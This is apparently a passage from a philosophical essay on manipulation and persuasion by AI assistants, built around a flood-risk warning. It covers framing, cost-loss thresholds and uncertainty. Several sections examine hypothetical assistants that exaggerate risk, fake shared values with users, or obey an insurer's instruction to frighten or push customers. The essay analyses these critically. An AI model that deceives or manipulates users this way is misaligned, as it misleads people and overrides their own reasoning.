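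A system's function is hard to identify when training rewards several things at once, such as accuracy, friendliness and repeat customers. Klenk also admits that all generative AI might be manipulative under the account, since predicting text isn't the same as trying to show anyone a reason. The label would then be no help in distinguishing good systems from bad ones.

Klenk suggests comparing what a system says with what it would say if its aim were to show the user their reasons. A difference would suggest that the system is indifferent to showing those reasons, but finding none would prove little, because the clearest wording may also be the most persuasive. A more revealing test, from Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, is whether the speaker would have switched methods if the one they used had not shown the listener a reason. A developer could try this by telling the assistant that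 the house stands on a hill with almost no flood risk. If the assistant still says that self-reliant people prepare for floods, it wasn't saying so because of the risk.

None of this requires settling whether the assistant has intentions, but intent is still relevant. If an insurance company tells an assistant to frighten customers, the company has the intention that Noggle's account requires and uses the assistant to act on it.

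### Why is manipulation wrong?

Suppose the assistant exaggerates the risk to get the householder to buy flood barriers. Two years later the river rises and the barriers save the house.

Harm to the target makes manipulation worse, but it doesn't fully explain why manipulation is wrong. Few philosophers think it does, since people can object to manipulation that was good for them. If harm were the full explanation, the assistant would have done nothing wrong.

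The most common explanation is that manipulation damages autonomy, a person's capacity to form beliefs and make choices by their own reasoning and values. Susser and colleagues consider this a deeper harm of online manipulation than the economic loss. The householder chose the barriers based on a risk that the assistant had distorted, so the choice was less fully their own.

Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that autonomous people wouldn't reject all manipulation, since courtship often involves some. Manipulation also seems to protect autonomy in some cases. Suppose a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Most people would forgive the friend, yet it would have been better to help the woman another way. If manipulation were wrong only when it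 reduced a person's overall autonomy, the friend would have done nothing to forgive. A defender of the autonomy explanation can answer that the friend briefly reduced the woman's autonomy to increase it later.

On another view, manipulation is wrong because it is disrespectful. Noggle argues that people, as rational agents, try to have true beliefs and act on good reasons, and that trying to thwart this treats them as less than persons. For Renzo, the disrespect lies in using a person's own reasoning as a tool for the manipulator's ends, even when the manipulation is paternalistic and aims at the target's own good. The assistant was trying to keep the householder safe, but it didn't treat them as someone free to decide whether and how to pursue safety. Disrespect explains what was wrong with the exaggeration better than harm does, and the explanation doesn't depend on whether the householder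 ended up more or less autonomous.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) combines an argument from respect with one from welfare. The welfare argument is that people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so an outsider who chooses for them is likely to choose worse. The householder might have been planning to sell the house the next spring, or saving for an operation. An assistant that exaggerates the risk because it is sure of the right answer may not know a fact that would change it.

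Some philosophers doubt that manipulation is a distinct wrong. Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right. Cohen thinks manipulation isn't typically bad, and he counts many of the small maneuvers that smooth over social awkwardness as manipulation. The others mostly wouldn't, so his disagreement with them is partly about what the word means.

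### Can a good outcome excuse it?

Very few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. If an interrogator can find a hidden bomb only by manipulating the person who planted it, most people would want the interrogator to do so. Baron combines two explanations for this. The first is that manipulation always counts against an action but other things can outweigh it. The second is that manipulation is only presumed wrong, and in some settings the presumption fails altogether, as when players mislead each other in a game.

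Gorin considers a doctor who frames the figures so that a severely depressed patient makes the choice they would endorse when well. Gorin thinks this is manipulation but not even slightly wrong, because the patient isn't responding well to reasons and the doctor is aiming at something the patient has good reason to do by their own standards. Noggle, considering cases where nothing else would work, is more cautious and holds that manipulating someone for their own good degrades them. On this view, whether it is permissible depends partly on how important the result is and how far the person falls short of the ideals in the process.

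That last condition is hard for an assistant to meet. A householder who asks about flooding is already listening, and the assistant can explain the figures again, compare the costs or describe what happened to the house next door. Even if the water is rising, the assistant can say "Leave now, because the road will be under water in an hour", which is urgent but not manipulative, provided it is true. And a householder who understands the 26% and does nothing hasn't shown that they can't respond to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against using the idea of manipulation to dismiss the choices of people whose needs and values we don't understand, and the same caution applies to using those choices as an excuse to manipulate them.

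### Verdicts on the flood warning

The accounts agree about the original warning, provided the householder can easily find out why the assistant chose its opening. They mostly agree about a version that omits the short river record to make the estimate sound more certain and get the householder to act. They disagree about a version with the original wording, which a system has kept only because it is effective.

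| Account | Original warning | Same words, kept only because they get results | Short river record left out to get the householder to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Not manipulative | Manipulative if the householder can't easily find this out | Manipulative |
| Trickery (Noggle, Mills) | Not manipulative | Manipulative only if the speaker thinks the reason is a bad one | Manipulative |
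| Trickery (Barnhill) | Not manipulative | Manipulative only if it misleads the householder against their interests | Manipulative if likely to be against their interests |
| Pressure | Not manipulative | No pressure | No pressure, but perhaps manipulative in another way |
| Interference with reasons | Not manipulative | Manipulative only if meant to make the householder respond badly to their reasons | Manipulative |
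| Indifference | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |

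## May an assistant argue from values it does not hold?

An assistant may explain how a flood would affect something a householder values, whether or not it shares that value, but it should not pretend to share a value it does not hold. Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker who avoids such pretence may argue from premises that only the listener accepts.

### A candidate who quotes Scripture

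In Gorin's case *Election*, a presidential candidate named Jones needs the votes of religious conservatives. He regularly quotes Scripture while arguing for his policies, although he is very skeptical that God exists or that Scripture is true. Gorin thinks Jones plausibly manipulates the voters he wins this way. Jones relies on them to infer that he is like them and to count that in his favor.

The voters can't check a candidate's view on every question that might come up in four years. They sensibly use shared faith as a clue to how he will decide, but the clue Jones gives them is false.

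Suppose Jones said instead, "I'm not a believer, but you are, and these verses tell you to feed the hungry. My policy would do that." He would be quoting the same verses to the same people for the same purpose, but without misleading anyone about his faith. So quoting a text he doesn't believe isn't wrong in itself. Now suppose Jones is devout but privately thinks the verses he quotes have nothing to do with his policy. He would be misleading his listeners about the argument, even though his faith is real. A speaker can fake either membership in the listener's group or belief in the argument, and an assistant could do both.

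Bernie Sanders came close to openly arguing from values he did not hold in a 2015 speech at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution. The political philosophers Stevens and Clayton recount in *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable* that Sanders presented himself as a secularized Jew, then used New Testament passages to argue that Christians should see income inequality as one of the great moral issues of the time.

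### Only reasons the speaker accepts

Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion are stricter. As Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, sets them out, an attempt to persuade is neither coercive nor manipulative if it meets these conditions on reasons, along with the ones on emotions when it appeals to feelings:

- **Reasons:** The speaker offers the listener the same reasons that convinced the speaker.
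- **Aim:** The speaker wants both of them to learn the truth or reach an agreement, and is willing to change their own mind.
- **Source of the emotion:** Whatever makes the listener feel an emotion also made the speaker feel it.
- **Genuine emotion:** The speaker really has the emotions they express.

Noggle gives the example of a politician who fears immigration because immigrants might become citizens and vote for the other party. If the politician frightens voters by portraying immigrants as criminals, the politician and the voters both fear immigration, but for different reasons, so the appeal breaks Dowding's rule about the source of the emotion.

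Persuasion that meets the conditions on reasons and aims is not manipulative, but persuasion can fail them without being manipulative. In *Power and persuasion* (2016), Dowding accepts that perhaps no real conversation fully meets these conditions, and uses them to judge how manipulative a conversation is.

Taken literally, the rule about reasons counts against some ordinary kindness. Suppose a pharmacist tells a Muslim customer, "These capsules contain pork gelatin, so you may want the tablets." The pharmacist eats pork and would happily take the capsules, so this reason wouldn't move the pharmacist, but nobody would call the advice manipulation. Dowding and a coauthor have since relaxed the rule. Speakers must think the reason supports the conclusion and must not hide relevant information, but they may have other reasons for not acting on that reason themselves. The pharmacist can meet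 that standard because they think a customer who avoids pork has a reason to choose the tablets.

The rules about emotion are harder for an assistant to follow. "I'm really worried about your house" breaks them if the assistant feels nothing, even if the flood risk is serious. It could instead say that the water might reach the furnace and close the road. Strictly, if this frightens the householder, it still breaks the rule about the source of the emotion, because the assistant isn't afraid of the water. But a firefighter who is no longer afraid of fires may still frighten people out of a burning building by telling them how fast the fire is spreading. Both warnings are acceptable because the danger justifies the fear and nobody fakes a feeling.

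### Arguing from the listener's premises

The American philosopher John Rawls allowed people to argue from beliefs they do not hold. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) asked how people with conflicting religious and philosophical beliefs can all support a constitutional democracy. Part of his answer was reasoning from conjecture, in which a speaker argues from what they believe to be other people's basic doctrines, to show them that they can accept democratic principles on their own terms. For example, an atheist might suggest to a believer that religious toleration is one of the limits God sets on human liberty. The atheist offers this as something the believer could assert, without asserting it themselves.

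Rawls required anyone arguing from values they do not hold to be sincere, by explaining what they are trying to do and saying that the premises are not their own. Jones did neither, while Sanders at least told his audience that he did not share their faith.

A speaker who argues from a listener's premises still personally claims that the conclusion follows from them. Sanders could quote the New Testament without believing it was the word of God, but he had to believe that the passages he quoted were relevant to inequality. Otherwise he would have been passing off a bad argument as a good one, and being open about his own faith would not have excused that.

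Rawls also didn't let conjecture replace reasons that everyone can share. He held that people may bring religious or philosophical doctrines into political debate at any time, but that in due course they must also give political reasons that don't depend on those doctrines. In his view, justifying a policy to each group on its own terms doesn't give citizens a common basis for it.

He was writing about constitutions and basic justice, and a homeowner doesn't have to justify to the whole public a decision to raise a furnace. Still, an assistant can follow a similar rule. It can give two neighbors the same flood estimate and the same account of the river records, even if it mentions a different value to each. If the town later proposes a levee, the neighbors can argue about it from the same facts.

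### Being sincere and seeming sincere

In 2012, the law professor Micah Schwartzman defended reasoning from conjecture against the objections that it is insincere, that it is cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret someone else's tradition.

Disclosure is the main defense against the charge of insincerity, because a speaker who says "I don't believe this, but you do" isn't misrepresenting their own beliefs. The charge of cultural imperialism is that outsiders impose foreign values on a community. Stevens and Clayton answer that conjecture argues from values the community already accepts. They also cite Schwartzman on cases where an outsider may do better than a member, such as when a member making the same argument would risk being ostracized or branded a heretic.

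Schwartzman suggested that outsiders can establish their authority by showing how thoroughly they have studied the tradition. Some believers will reply that nobody can understand their faith without living it. According to Stevens and Clayton, Schwartzman answers that this standard is unreasonably high, and that a view outsiders can't adequately learn about is hardly a suitable basis for political power. This answer is less useful to an assistant, because a householder deciding what to do about their own furnace isn't trying to exercise political power over others.

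Clayton and Stevens argued in 2014 that politicians and political philosophers should leave religious arguments to others. A politician who publicly commits to one religious view may alienate citizens of other faiths, and one who argues only about what believers should conclude, without sharing their belief, may seem disingenuous. Clayton and Stevens therefore preferred that believers persuade others of the same faith.

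Baldwin Wong replied in 2018 that a politician can avoid both dangers by being honest and open-minded. An honest politician discloses their own beliefs, their rejection of the listener's beliefs, and their purpose in arguing. An open-minded politician is willing to change their views, and even to give up liberal politics, if the listener has the better argument.

Stevens and Clayton agreed that sincere conjecture requires all this, but answered that a sincere speaker can still seem insincere. Believers may suspect that someone with a political goal can't read their scripture without bias, or find it arrogant for an outsider to correct people who have lived their faith for decades. Disclosure can make matters worse, because someone who explains why a belief is probably false and then argues from it anyway may sound as though they are humoring the believer. This objection concerns effectiveness,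 not honesty. Stevens and Clayton call the choice of strategy an empirical question, but their case for insiders rests on argument, not on experiments comparing the strategies.

A politician who claims to be Baptist in one town and Catholic in the next will soon be caught. An assistant talks to each user in private, so it could claim a different faith in every conversation without alienating anyone, but it would be lying. If it is open about being an outsider, it may lose some credibility, but it can make up for this by quoting insiders. When a user asks what their church teaches about preparing for disasters, the assistant can quote the church's leaders by name instead of preaching.

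The assistant can also meet something like Wong's standard of open-mindedness by letting the householder's answers change its advice. If the householder mentions that the town raised the riverbank last year, the assistant should check whether the estimate takes that into account. If an insurance company has told the assistant to recommend a policy whatever the householder says, the assistant is only pretending to discuss the matter.

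### How do people feel about using the other side's values?

In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024) asked 249 American liberals who cared about the environment to imagine running a workshop for local conservatives. Participants chose between two messages supporting environmental protection. One used liberal language, referring to poor communities and "greedy corporations", and the other used conservative language, appealing to patriotism.

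Seventy-three percent chose the conservative message. People were more likely to choose it if effectiveness mattered more to their decision, and more likely to choose the liberal message if being true to their own beliefs mattered more.

Participants also rated how each message made them feel, from 1 to 5. For positive feelings, such as being sincere and comfortable with themselves, those who chose the conservative message rated it 3.09 and the liberal one 3.27. Those who chose the liberal message rated it 3.75 and the conservative one 3.17. Both groups therefore felt more integrity about the liberal message, but the difference was small among those who chose the conservative one. Ratings for negative feelings, such as dishonesty, were close to the bottom of the scale for both messages.

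Participants' comments show that people can choose the same message with very different attitudes. One person who chose the conservative message explained that not being a conservative didn't mean rejecting it. That person could use the message and still follow Dowding's rule about reasons. Another chose it because they thought conservatives had no compassion or love for the environment and cared only about what they could get out of it. One participant who rejected the message thought it might work better in some communities but found it "too disingenuous".

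The workshop was imaginary and all the participants were liberals. Conservatives may be just as willing to argue from the other side's values. In an earlier test by Feinberg and Willer, 85% of 105 conservatives thought the text matched to liberal values would be more effective, and 94% of those would have used it. The two environmental messages also differed in more than their values. Several people avoided the liberal one because they expected the phrase "greedy corporations" to antagonize the audience. Participants could not choose to say, "I'm a liberal, but here is why this might matter to you."

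How speakers feel is a poor guide to whether they are being honest, since Jones might feel comfortable. But discomfort seems to hold some people back, and a developer who trains an assistant to persuade can't assume that it will have a similar reluctance.

### "As someone who" and "we who"

An assistant could open its flood warning in several ways, which make different claims about the householder and about itself.

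| Opening | Claim about the householder | Claim about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "If you'd rather not have to wait for help..." | None | None |
| "As someone who values self-reliance, you may care that..." | They value self-reliance | None |
| "We who value self-reliance..." | They value self-reliance | It does too, and belongs with them |

"As someone who values self-reliance" is a fair summary if the householder has said they value it. If the assistant is guessing, the phrase may be wrong or presumptuous, but the householder can easily correct it, and "you may care" leaves them free to disagree.

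An assistant that says "we who value self-reliance" gives the householder a reason to trust it that has nothing to do with the river. By seeming to belong to the householder's group, it also removes any worry that accepting the warning would set the householder apart from that group. An assistant that fakes membership is therefore doing what Jones did, even if every number in its warning is correct. It breaks Dowding's rule if the value had no part in convincing the assistant, and it breaks Rawls's because it hides that the premise isn't its own.

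Dowding and Rawls might also object to "as someone who values self-reliance". Dowding's original rule counts against the phrase if independence plays no part in the assistant's own case for flood-proofing. The relaxed rule allows it if independence is an advantage of flood-proofing. Rawls would want the assistant to say that the value isn't its own, but "I don't value self-reliance myself" would be odd in a flood warning and might sound dismissive.

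That disclaimer matters only if the householder would otherwise assume that the assistant shares the value. A candidate who quotes scripture at a campaign rally suggests that they are religious, but an assistant that says "you may care" reveals nothing about its own outlook. An assistant that has a folksy name and often complains about officials is more misleading, and should correct the impression that it shares the householder's values even if the householder never asks.

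Some objections remain even when an assistant words its argument honestly. In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall assumes that people maintain many political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as keeping their friends, while taking pride in having reasoned well. On this view, someone who tries to change such a belief can ignore the personal reasons, which is insensitive, or point them out, which is uncivil. They can also use those reasons covertly, treating the reasons as "psychological puppet strings".

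Suppose the householder rejects FEMA's flood map partly because all their friends do. If an assistant quietly cites First Street so that the householder can accept the number without siding with the government, it is using a hidden cause of their beliefs to influence them. Marshall thinks informed consent can remove the disrespect, so the assistant could say, "FEMA and First Street give about the same figure for your house. Whose method would you like to look at?" The householder can then choose a source they trust, knowing the two agree. Marshall's objection applies less to an appeal to independence, because not having to wait for help is a reason to prepare for a flood rather than a hidden cause of the householder's beliefs about the river.

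An assistant that avoids mentioning values can still fail to respect the user. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, shares the worry that appealing to values the listener presumably holds can restrict their freedom to make up their own mind, but argues that plain argument can do so too. In an example from the philosopher George Tsai, a father bombards his daughter with arguments for going to law school instead of studying philosophy. Even if the arguments are good, pressing them on her makes it harder for her to think the choice through for herself. In the same way, an assistant that never mentions self-reliance but gives another argument for a flood barrier every time the householder hesitates is less respectful than one that mentions self-reliance once and stops.

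### Does an assistant have values it could misrepresent?

If an assistant has no values, its statement "we who value self-reliance" is false. The statement could be true if training has given the assistant something like values, such as a steady tendency to give cautious answers, but those values are unlikely to match every user's worldview. An assistant that tells one neighbor "we who value self-reliance" and the next "we who believe in pulling together" isn't describing a settled outlook. A person can care about both independence and community, but would still mislead the neighbors by claiming a bond with each over whichever value that neighbor preferred. "We" can also suggest shared experience that the assistant doesn't have, such as waiting for a relief payment.

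One can therefore reject the feigned "we" without settling whether assistants have values. Dowding's rule about reasons is harder to apply because it depends on what convinced the speaker. Noggle points out a similar problem with campaign advertisements. Dozens of people may work on one, and it isn't clear whose view of the reasons counts. What an assistant tells the householder may depend on its developer, the people who rated its answers during training, and a company that has added its own instructions. They may disagree about independence, and probably none of them considered this householder's situation.

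An assistant's consistency is easier to check than its values. If it tells a householder that independence is a good reason to flood-proof a home, it should give the same assessment to someone else who asks about the argument without revealing any values.

### What does the assistant have to believe?

An assistant can explain how a risk affects a user's values without sharing them. The householder decides how much independence matters to them. The assistant has to vouch only for the claim that a flood could leave them dependent on other people, which is true or false whatever anyone thinks of independence. Similarly, an accountant can explain the tax rules on donating to a church without belonging to it.

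Factual beliefs are different from values. Suppose the householder thinks officials flood the valley on purpose by opening a dam. The assistant could say, "Then you'd better raise the furnace before they do it again." This might save the furnace, but the householder would reasonably take it as agreement with a claim the assistant has no good reason to believe. People can decide for themselves how much they value independence, but whether someone opened a dam is a matter of fact. The assistant should say that it has seen no evidence for the claim and give reasons to raise the furnace that don't depend on it.

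An assistant should also refuse to appeal to some values even when it could do so openly. Suppose the householder despises the people who would share the emergency shelter. "You'd hate being stuck in there with them" might be true, wouldn't imply that the assistant shared the feeling, and might persuade the householder to raise the furnace. But it would also encourage contempt for the neighbors. The argument that presented uninsured Americans as unclean and infected has the same fault, and adding "I don't see these people that way, but you might" would not have made it fairer to them.

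## Where do a user's values belong in an uncertain forecast?

Two householders who agree on a flood risk can sensibly make different choices, as a rule from early twentieth-century weather forecasting shows. The user's values determine how bad a flood would be and how much of a burden it is to prepare for one, while the evidence determines how likely the flood is. The division isn't perfect, because forecasters have to make value judgments of their own before they can report a number.

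### The cost-loss rule

Suppose protecting a house against flooding costs C, and a flood would cause a loss of L if the house were unprotected. A householder who protects the house pays C whether or not there is a flood. One who doesn't protect it loses L only if there is a flood, so if the probability of a flood is p, the average loss is p × L. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, or equivalently, when p is greater than C/L.

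Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* calls C/L the user's cost-loss ratio. Each user should act when the probability of the event exceeds their own ratio.

Suppose flood-proofing costs $20,000 and would prevent $150,000 of damage. The threshold for protecting the house is then a flood probability of 20,000/150,000, or 13.3%. The best estimate of that probability over the thirty years of the mortgage is 26%, so the householder should protect the house. Going without protection would cost $39,000 on average (0.26 × 150,000), almost twice the price of the work. This simple calculation assumes that the protection works completely, at most one flood occurs, and a loss in thirty years matters as much as a loss tomorrow.

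Users' thresholds for acting vary a lot. Richardson lists studies that found cost-loss ratios of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, 0.03 for people drying raisins and 0.125 for crews who grit winter roads. An orchardist might therefore act on a 6% chance of damaging weather while a road crew waits, even though both believe the same forecast.

The cost and the loss don't have to be financial. *Probability Forecasting II*, a set of University of Utah lecture notes, says that a cost may be merely personal or emotional. In the notes, the client estimates the losses and the forecaster supplies accurate probabilities.

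This gives the householder's love of independence a proper place in the decision. If they would pay $50,000 to avoid months of depending on relief workers, the loss rises to $200,000 and the threshold falls to 10%. Values can also count against protection. Suppose the work would destroy a porch that the householder's father built, and they would want $25,000 to make up for it. The cost then rises to $45,000 and the threshold to 30%, so leaving the house alone is sensible at 26%. An assistant can help with either calculation by asking what a flood would mean to the householder, but it has no reason to change the 26% in either case.

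How long the householder plans to keep the house also matters. The chance of a flood is 4.9% over five years, well below 13.3%, and 14% over fifteen years, just above it.

Richardson points out that the simple rule assumes a user who cares only about average expense over many decisions. That might describe an airline that loads extra fuel every day, but it doesn't describe a family with one house. The remedy is to replace dollars with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the person. If losing $150,000 would ruin the householder, they might weigh the loss at twice its dollar value, which would lower their threshold to 6.7%.

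### When the range includes the threshold

The range of 14% to 45% over thirty years is entirely above 13.3%, so the uncertainty makes no difference to a householder with that threshold. But suppose the river record is so short that the yearly chance could be as low as 0.3% rather than 0.5%. The low end of the thirty-year range is then 1 − 0.997^30, or about 9%, so the range includes the threshold.

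| Chance over 30 years | Average loss without protection | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (low end) | $13,500 | Don't spend $20,000 |
| 26% (best estimate) | $39,000 | Protect |
| 45% (high end) | $67,500 | Protect |

Quoting only one end of the range could now change the decision. "As low as 9%" would make the work look like a waste of money, and "as high as 45%" would make it look obviously worthwhile. Both figures are accurate, but a user who sees only one is missing the figure that supports the opposite choice.

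If 26% is a fair average of all the possibilities, a householder who cares only about average expense should still protect the house, but may want better evidence first. Protection breaks even at a yearly chance of about 0.48%, so it would be useful to learn whether the house's true chance is above or below that. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the true yearly figure is 0.3%. A survey that revealed this would save the householder $6,500 on average, because protection costs $20,000 and the average loss without it would be $13,500. Since there is only a one-in-three chance of that result, the survey is worth about $2,200 beforehand. A $500 survey would therefore be worth buying, but a householder who heard only "as high as 45%" would see no reason to order one.

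### When is the evidence strong enough for a warning?

A forecaster who gives a probability lets users decide how high the risk must be before they act, instead of deciding for them by simply saying "Protect your house."

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) uses Aesop's fable to illustrate the problem. In its example, six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help the shepherd boy, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The cost-loss ratio is $60/$600, or 0.1, so the boy should raise the alarm whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf. As many as nine in ten of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped listening after two or three false alarms.

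A forecaster might wait for stronger evidence before issuing a warning, so that people still pay attention when it matters. Roulston and Smith modeled this by assuming that people obey more warnings when forecasters set a higher threshold. In the simplest version, where protection costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold was a probability of about 58%. The UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. But the 58% depends on convenient assumptions about how people respond to warnings, and the researchers admitted that nobody understood those responses well. When they made high-probability forecasts rare and users very intolerant of false alarms, adjusting the threshold reduced average costs by less than 5%.

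They advised forecasters to state probabilities and leave the decision to users, unless the forecasters are willing to spell out and defend their assumptions about users' costs and patience. Richardson's results suggest how much users can gain from this. With a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead, users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, while those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. Every user did better with probabilities, provided they acted at their own threshold.

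Even a forecaster who only reports probabilities has to make value judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

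Rudner argued that a scientist cannot avoid this by reporting a probability instead of accepting a hypothesis, because reporting a probability means accepting that the evidence supports that number. Heather Douglas later extended the argument to earlier stages of research, where scientists choose methods and interpret unclear data. John (2018) describes such a choice in *Scientific deceit*. Guidelines may require researchers to test a toxic chemical on rats without specifying which kind, so a researcher can choose the kind likely to give the result they want.

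Flood estimates involve similar choices. Suppose an old newspaper describes a flood in 1913 that no gauge measured. A hydrologist who counts it puts the yearly chance of a flood at 1.4%, or 34% over thirty years. One who leaves it out gets 0.8%, or 21%. The first may be more worried about missing a real danger, and the second about wasting people's money. For a householder with a threshold of 13.3%, protection is worthwhile under either estimate. For the one who wants to keep the porch, whose threshold is 30%, it is worthwhile only if the hydrologist counts the 1913 flood.

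The flood probability depends on judgment as well as evidence. An assistant still shouldn't change that judgment to suit each user by counting the 1913 flood for worriers and ignoring it for people who dislike officials. It can give everyone both estimates, 34% with the 1913 flood and 21% without it, and explain why experts might disagree. The householder can then see whether the disagreement affects their decision.

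### Wording the same risk

People may respond differently to the same risk depending on how someone words it. Suppose a barrier would lower one house's chance of flooding from 26% to 13%. The relative risk reduction, the share of the original risk that the barrier removes, is 50%, and the absolute reduction is 13 percentage points. For a house on higher ground, the same barrier might lower the chance from 2% to 1%. "Halves your risk" is true of both houses, but the second house's risk falls by only 1 percentage point.

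The cost-loss rule depends on the absolute figure. At the first house, the barrier prevents an average loss of $19,500 (0.13 × 150,000), so it isn't quite worth its $20,000 cost. At the second, it prevents an average loss of only $1,500.

Speakers can also give the benefit in relative terms and the harm in absolute ones, as in "This barrier cuts your risk by 50%, with only a 2% chance of damaging the foundations." In absolute terms, the benefit at the first house is 13 percentage points and the harm is 2.

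People can't be relied on to notice when a message leaves out harms. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey in which 763 people chose the most trustworthy of four messages about vaccines. The message that gave both benefits and harms as absolute risks was chosen by 28.3%, and almost the same share, 29.0%, chose one that gave only the benefit, as a relative risk. The message that mixed relative and absolute risks did worst, at 19.1%, so people may have sensed that it was unfair.

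The time span has a similar effect. A 1% yearly chance is about 1 in 1,200 in any given month and just over 50% over seventy years.

Fear appeals describe a danger vividly to get people to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation, including trying to change someone's mind about an option by making them more afraid of it. In *Legislation*, one of Gorin's cases, officials want a law that would strengthen their hold on power and enrich their patrons. They first frighten the public through a compliant media, then present the law as a security measure. Frightened citizens give too much weight to safety, and the law passes with little opposition.

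Vivid detail can also inform. A householder who thinks of a flood as a ruined carpet may not have considered mold, lost photographs or four months in a rented apartment. Describing these helps them estimate the loss, but it may also make the flood feel more likely, even though the description is not evidence of that. An assistant can reduce this effect by stating the 26% probability alongside the description.

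Fear may sometimes make people's view of a risk match the evidence better. Roulston and Smith mention research from the 1970s on people's unwillingness to insure against improbable but potentially catastrophic events. If the householder treats a 26% chance as zero, a description that makes them take it seriously corrects a mistake, but it would introduce a new one if they then treated 26% as a certainty.

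### Is deliberate framing innocent because framing is unavoidable?

Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Gorin bases the case *Futile Treatment* on this effect.

Ms. Jackson is ninety, and Dr. Rasmussin believes she has no more than six months to live. She wants a treatment for an ailment that isn't life-threatening. The treatment is expensive and scarce, and giving it to her would mean denying it to someone younger or healthier. The doctor has already decided against it. But Ms. Jackson believes that nothing that might improve her health or extend her life is futile, and the doctor doesn't want to hurt her by disagreeing. So instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive the treatment, he tells her that 10% don't. She decides it is too risky and "refuses" it.

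Gorin thinks the doctor manipulated the patient, although the figure he gave was true and he said nothing to upset her. Given how much she valued treatment, she would have insisted on it if he had mentioned survival instead.

The cost-loss rule helps show what the doctor did wrong. He had a serious reason to refuse, since another patient would benefit more. But that reason was about using a scarce treatment fairly, not about how dangerous it was for Ms. Jackson. By making the danger seem larger, he got her to act on his values while she believed she was acting on her own. He could have told her that the hospital was giving the treatment to someone else. She would have been angry, but she could have argued with him or asked for another opinion.

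Some defenders of nudges (subtle, non-coercive influences on decisions) would point out that the doctor had to say something. He could give the survival rate or the death rate, and even if he gave both, one had to come first. If every version pushes the patient in some direction, they argue, choosing the direction deliberately isn't manipulative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that some unintended non-rational influence on people is inevitable, but that this doesn't by itself make it legitimate to use such influence on purpose. Similarly, passengers on a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't make it legitimate for a man to bump his rival off the car on purpose.

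The reply is a sound answer to the excuse that framing is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that every deliberate framing is wrong. The subway comparison also fails in one respect. A passenger can stand still and leave the bumping to chance, but a doctor who knows how survival and death rates affect patients will have some idea of the effect whichever figure he puts first. Asking him to frame the figures innocently by not thinking about it would be pointless.

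A doctor can control his reason for choosing how to present the figures. He might tell every patient, "Of 100 people who have this treatment, 90 survive and 10 die." The order may still have some effect, but the patient has both figures, and the doctor hasn't picked the order to get a particular answer from her. An assistant could likewise give every householder the 26% chance of a flood and the 74% chance of staying dry, in the same order. If it led with 74% only for people it wanted to reassure, it would be choosing the order for its effect on them, as Dr. Rasmussin did.

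### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts often worry that if they admit how unsure they are, people will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a number about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only the number. A second also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000" for the number of unemployed people. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

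| What people read | Trust in the number (1 to 7) | Trust in the report's writers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by one point. The range lowered it slightly, but that drop could have been due to chance. Across the four online experiments combined, the range did lower trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the verbal statement. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

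On the BBC's website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a news story on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the 3.9% rate made the figure seem less certain, as it should, without clearly lowering trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. But these readers already thought well of the statisticians. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested 10,519 people and found that a range might slightly lower trust in a COVID-19 statistic but did not affect trust in its source.

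Vague admissions of doubt seem to reduce trust more than exact ones. A householder who hears that the flood risk "could be somewhat higher or lower" can't tell whether that means 25% to 27% or 9% to 45%. In the experiments, the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but it also didn't make people see the number as more uncertain.

A range also needs explanation. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues made some ranges twice as wide as the original and others half as wide, with no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. An assistant could explain the range by connecting it to the decision: "At the low end, the work would cost more than it saves on average, but at the high end, it would clearly pay for itself."

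Most of these experiments concerned facts about the present, such as how many people are out of work, so their results may not fully apply to forecasts. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A householder who distrusts government might well be in the second group. But when van der Bles and colleagues used immigration figures, people with positive and negative views of immigration reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way.

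### How open should experts be?

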